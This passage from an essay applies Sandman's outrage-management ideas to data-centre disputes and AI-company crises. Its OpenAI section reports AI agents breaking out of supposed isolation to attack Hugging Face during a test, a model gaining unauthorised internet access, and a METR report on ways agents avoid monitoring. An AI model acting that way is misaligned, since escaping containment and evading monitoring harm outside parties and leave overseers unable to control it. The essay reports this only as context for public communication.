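| Accepting accountability | 1 | A draft agreement with the city set out how Beale would replace the water, but gave residents no obvious power of their own. |
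| Giving critics credit | 1 | Beale said it respected the community's input, but only after losing. |
| Total out of 10 | 3 | |

Telling people that they can't stop a project is not always a mistake. Sandman's wind farm client told the town this and suggested that the townspeople get their own political advice. It then said that fighting them would cost about $8 million, which it would rather spend on making the wind farm a better deal for them. Community leaders replied that their support was worth about $15 million, and the two sides began to bargain. In Tucson, by contrast, Beale had already decided what its $100 million would pay for.

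Beale Infrastructure may have missed a chance to bargain over water. Two days after the vote, the company said that other cooling designs could run a data centre with minimal water, but that it had not prioritised them because the city wanted more infrastructure for reclaimed water. Residents who cared most about water might have preferred one of those designs, and asking them to choose would have given them some control.

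This does not prove that poor communication killed Project Blue, because people in a desert city have good reasons to guard their water and might have opposed a humble and candid developer just as firmly. The city manager declared the project dead, and the city planned new rules for data centres. Some opponents were still willing to negotiate after their victory. An organiser with the No Desert Data Center Coalition said that some of its members would help work out how to protect the city's natural resources from future projects.

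Microsoft handled a similar dispute differently in Caledonia, a village in Wisconsin. After months of opposition, it gave up its chosen site in October 2025, days before a scheduled vote on rezoning, according to FOX6 News' *Data center in Caledonia; Microsoft shuts down plans to build*. The company said it was responding to residents' feedback and would work with local officials to find another site. Sandman predicts that a company will earn some goodwill if it makes an honest proposal and leaves when people turn it down. There was little sign of that goodwill in Caledonia. Milwaukee Magazine's *Sparks Fly As Big Data Centers Come to Small-Town Wisconsin* described the outcome as David beating Goliath. But the village had first known the plan by the mysterious name "Project Nova", so Microsoft hardly began with the honest proposal that Sandman's prediction assumes.

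### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

After a serious incident, an AI company has to deal with fear of its systems and anger at its conduct at the same time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. After a brief independent investigation, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

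Sandman (1998), in *Outrage Management in Mid-Crisis*, advises companies to speak quickly, admit what they don't know and make their first statement the most alarming one, so that later news is better than people feared. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", which doesn't play it down and implies that worse could happen. But the phrase obscures OpenAI's responsibility, because a warning shot normally comes from someone else and OpenAI was running the test. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A court has yet to rule on that allegation.

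In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) described several ways for an agent to avoid the company's monitoring. More careful wording in July would not have prevented either piece of bad news.

OpenAI has since changed its conduct. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it said that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It has also agreed to let four outside organisations, including METR, work inside the company as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. By Sandman's standards this is real accountability, though it gives outsiders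 less power than the gold company's critics, who had a veto and an enforceable contract.

Sandman's advice on anger doesn't fit an AI company well. He says that in a crisis, fear of the danger keeps people focused on precautions. He says anger at whoever caused the crisis, such as terrorists, can do the same, but anger at the people managing it only distracts. OpenAI both built the agents and has to contain them. It can't fairly ask the public to put off being angry, since that anger may help make the company improve its containment.

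### Helping people through a crisis

Sandman's *Crisis Communication* (2004) gives 25 recommendations for talking to people who are rightly afraid. Many contradict officials' instincts, which he thinks lead them to sound too confident and show too little emotion. He tells officials to treat fear as legitimate, share the dilemmas they face and give people a choice of things to do.

Sandman and his colleague Jody Lanard warn most strongly against over-reassurance. Sandman and Lanard (2004), in *Crisis Communication I*, say that people who are unsure how much to worry often become more alarmed when officials sound too reassuring, which is another example of the seesaw. If things turn out worse than officials promised, people are less likely to believe the officials' next statement.

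Some evidence suggests that candour is safe. Sandman describes a study of people living near American chemical plants in the 1990s. Telling them what to do in an emergency, and what the plant and emergency crews would do, tended to calm them and made them think an accident was less likely. But these people were hearing about a plan. If a company has no plan for agents that it can't shut down, it has less reassurance to offer, and the same openness might well frighten people more.

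The official response to the hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in May 2026 is a recent example of over-reassurance. Officials said there was nothing to worry about, but they sent experts in protective suits to meet the ship and flew apparently healthy passengers to a quarantine hospital in Nebraska. Sandman's *Hantavirus Uncertainty in the Wake of COVID* (2026), which consists of his emails to a CNN reporter, suggests that officials explain the contradiction by saying they are deliberately taking more precautions than they think they need, because they did too little about COVID at first and might be wrong again.

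After another break-in by AI agents, an official who followed this advice might say: "Of course this reminds people of films about machines that escape. We think we've found all the agents, but we aren't certain. We've asked the company to shut down more systems than we think is necessary, and we'll tell you on Friday what we've learned." The official accepts the fear, explains a precaution that might otherwise look like a sign of hidden danger, and tells people when to expect more information.

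theunbiasedscipod's *Are We "Calmmongering"?* raises a reasonable objection to encouraging officials to sound worried. It argues that people who remember the false reassurance of 2020 now require alarm before they find a message credible, and that a false alarm is bad communication too. The objection has little force against Sandman's emails, in which he wanted officials to explain why they didn't expect another pandemic. It has more force against his 2004 list, in which he tells communicators to err on the alarming side. An outbreak usually ends within months, so the public can see whether the alarm was excessive. Warnings about AI could go on for years without any such check, and if communicators habitually erred on the alarming side, people would gradually lose the ability to notice the mistake.

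Sandman expects people to over-react briefly to bad news, but he distinguishes this from panic, which he thinks is rare. He also thinks officials often say people are panicking when they only disagree with them. Someone who cancels an AI subscription after a break-in, or demands that the company shut down, may be wrong but isn't panicking. *Crisis Communication III* (Sandman and Lanard, 2004) recommends telling people in advance how they may feel, so that they can recognise an impulse they might want to resist. For example, a doctor can warn patients that they will probably want to stop taking a medicine before finishing it.

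### When outrage lasts too long or turns violent

Crisis communication was developed for emergencies that end. Sandman says that when an emergency goes on too long, drawing on reserves of outrage takes a heavy emotional and physical toll. He gives no evidence, though the claim is plausible. A person who fears losing control of AI has no date when it will be safe to relax. A campaign that calls every month decisive therefore asks for an effort few people can sustain. It would do better to give supporters tasks that end, such as writing before a particular vote, and to tell them when nothing is urgent.

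Some disputes have already become physical. *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development* (Gainor and Reiss, 2026) reports that a meeting in Memphis about data centres in October 2026 led to protests, calls to the police and a fist fight at City Hall. Two weeks later, the city's leaders rejected an 18-month pause on new data centres. Later that month, lawmakers in Aurora, Colorado, also turned down a moratorium. A resident told them, "We needed this moratorium and you all failed us" (Harford, 2026, *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'*). One fist fight is not a violent movement, and shouting "shame" at elected officials is ordinary protest.

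Sandman's account of power suggests a way to calm disputes. He thinks people who feel powerless act recklessly, and do the most damage when they have more power than they realise. He therefore advises organisations to be frank about what opponents can and can't change. A council that has effectively decided to allow a data centre could say so early, then let residents help set its noise limits and its distance from their homes. They would still be angry, but they could influence how the data centre affects them.

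He also recommends keeping the fiercest critics in the room and defending their right to speak, because other people often become more moderate to avoid sounding like them. This is good advice for dealing with people who shout, but the police should handle threats and assaults. Officials should not treat everyone else who shares the cause as a suspect. Campaigners have a responsibility too, because telling frightened people that extinction is nearly certain and politics is hopeless leaves them with no peaceful way to act on their fear.

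### The charge that outrage management disarms opponents

Sandman made much of his living by advising companies that people were angry at, including Shell, Exxon and Union Carbide. Burton argued in PR Watch, a newsletter critical of the public relations industry, that Sandman's approach splits moderate opponents from radical ones. Shell, for instance, invited about 90 groups to workshops on a gas project in the Peruvian rainforest. The workshops covered how to carry out the project but not whether to, and critics said the workshops divided the groups over whether to take part.

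Burton also criticised the community advisory panels that Sandman had helped promote in the chemical industry. Sandman told him that former troublemakers who joined a panel learned about the company's problems and were soon "sounding a lot like industry apologists". Sandman called this outrage reduction and denied it was co-optation. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, since in both cases the company's critics stop criticising it. An environmental campaigner told Burton that some panels had worked well for residents and others had been a disaster.

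Another target was Sandman's software for companies, which sorted people by how much they cared and how much power they had. Companies would make real concessions only to people with plenty of both, and could defeat those who cared a great deal but had little power. Sandman's 2008 column is gentler, but it still lists coercion as an option when opponents are weak. In it, he also admits that calming opponents can help a determined minority win approval for a project that most local people rightly but mildly oppose. He answers that raising outrage can equally help a minority block a good project.

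His fullest reply is in his 2025 essay. He says he often told clients the same things their fiercest critics did, and that very angry people can't discuss a hazard sensibly until somebody has dealt with their anger. After that, he says, they almost never calm down so much that they lose interest, and if the hazard really is too high, they will look at the evidence calmly and find that they were right to be upset.

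The last of these claims is hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory. In the same essay, he argues that calm people tend to see a situation as less dangerous, and that this is just as true when the company is lying. If so, calming people may lead them to miss a serious hazard. His example of a hazard too large for calm people to miss is people dying in the streets. Loss of control of AI might produce no such evidence until it was too late to act, so people worried about it can't count on the danger being obvious to others.

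Critics can protect themselves by asking what power they would still have if they stopped being angry. The gold company's opponents could have stopped campaigning and still enforced their contract years later, whereas members of an advisory panel who stop have only the company's goodwill to rely on. An AI company that wants to show it isn't just waiting for people to calm down could give its outside assessors the right to publish without its permission, or to halt a dangerous test.
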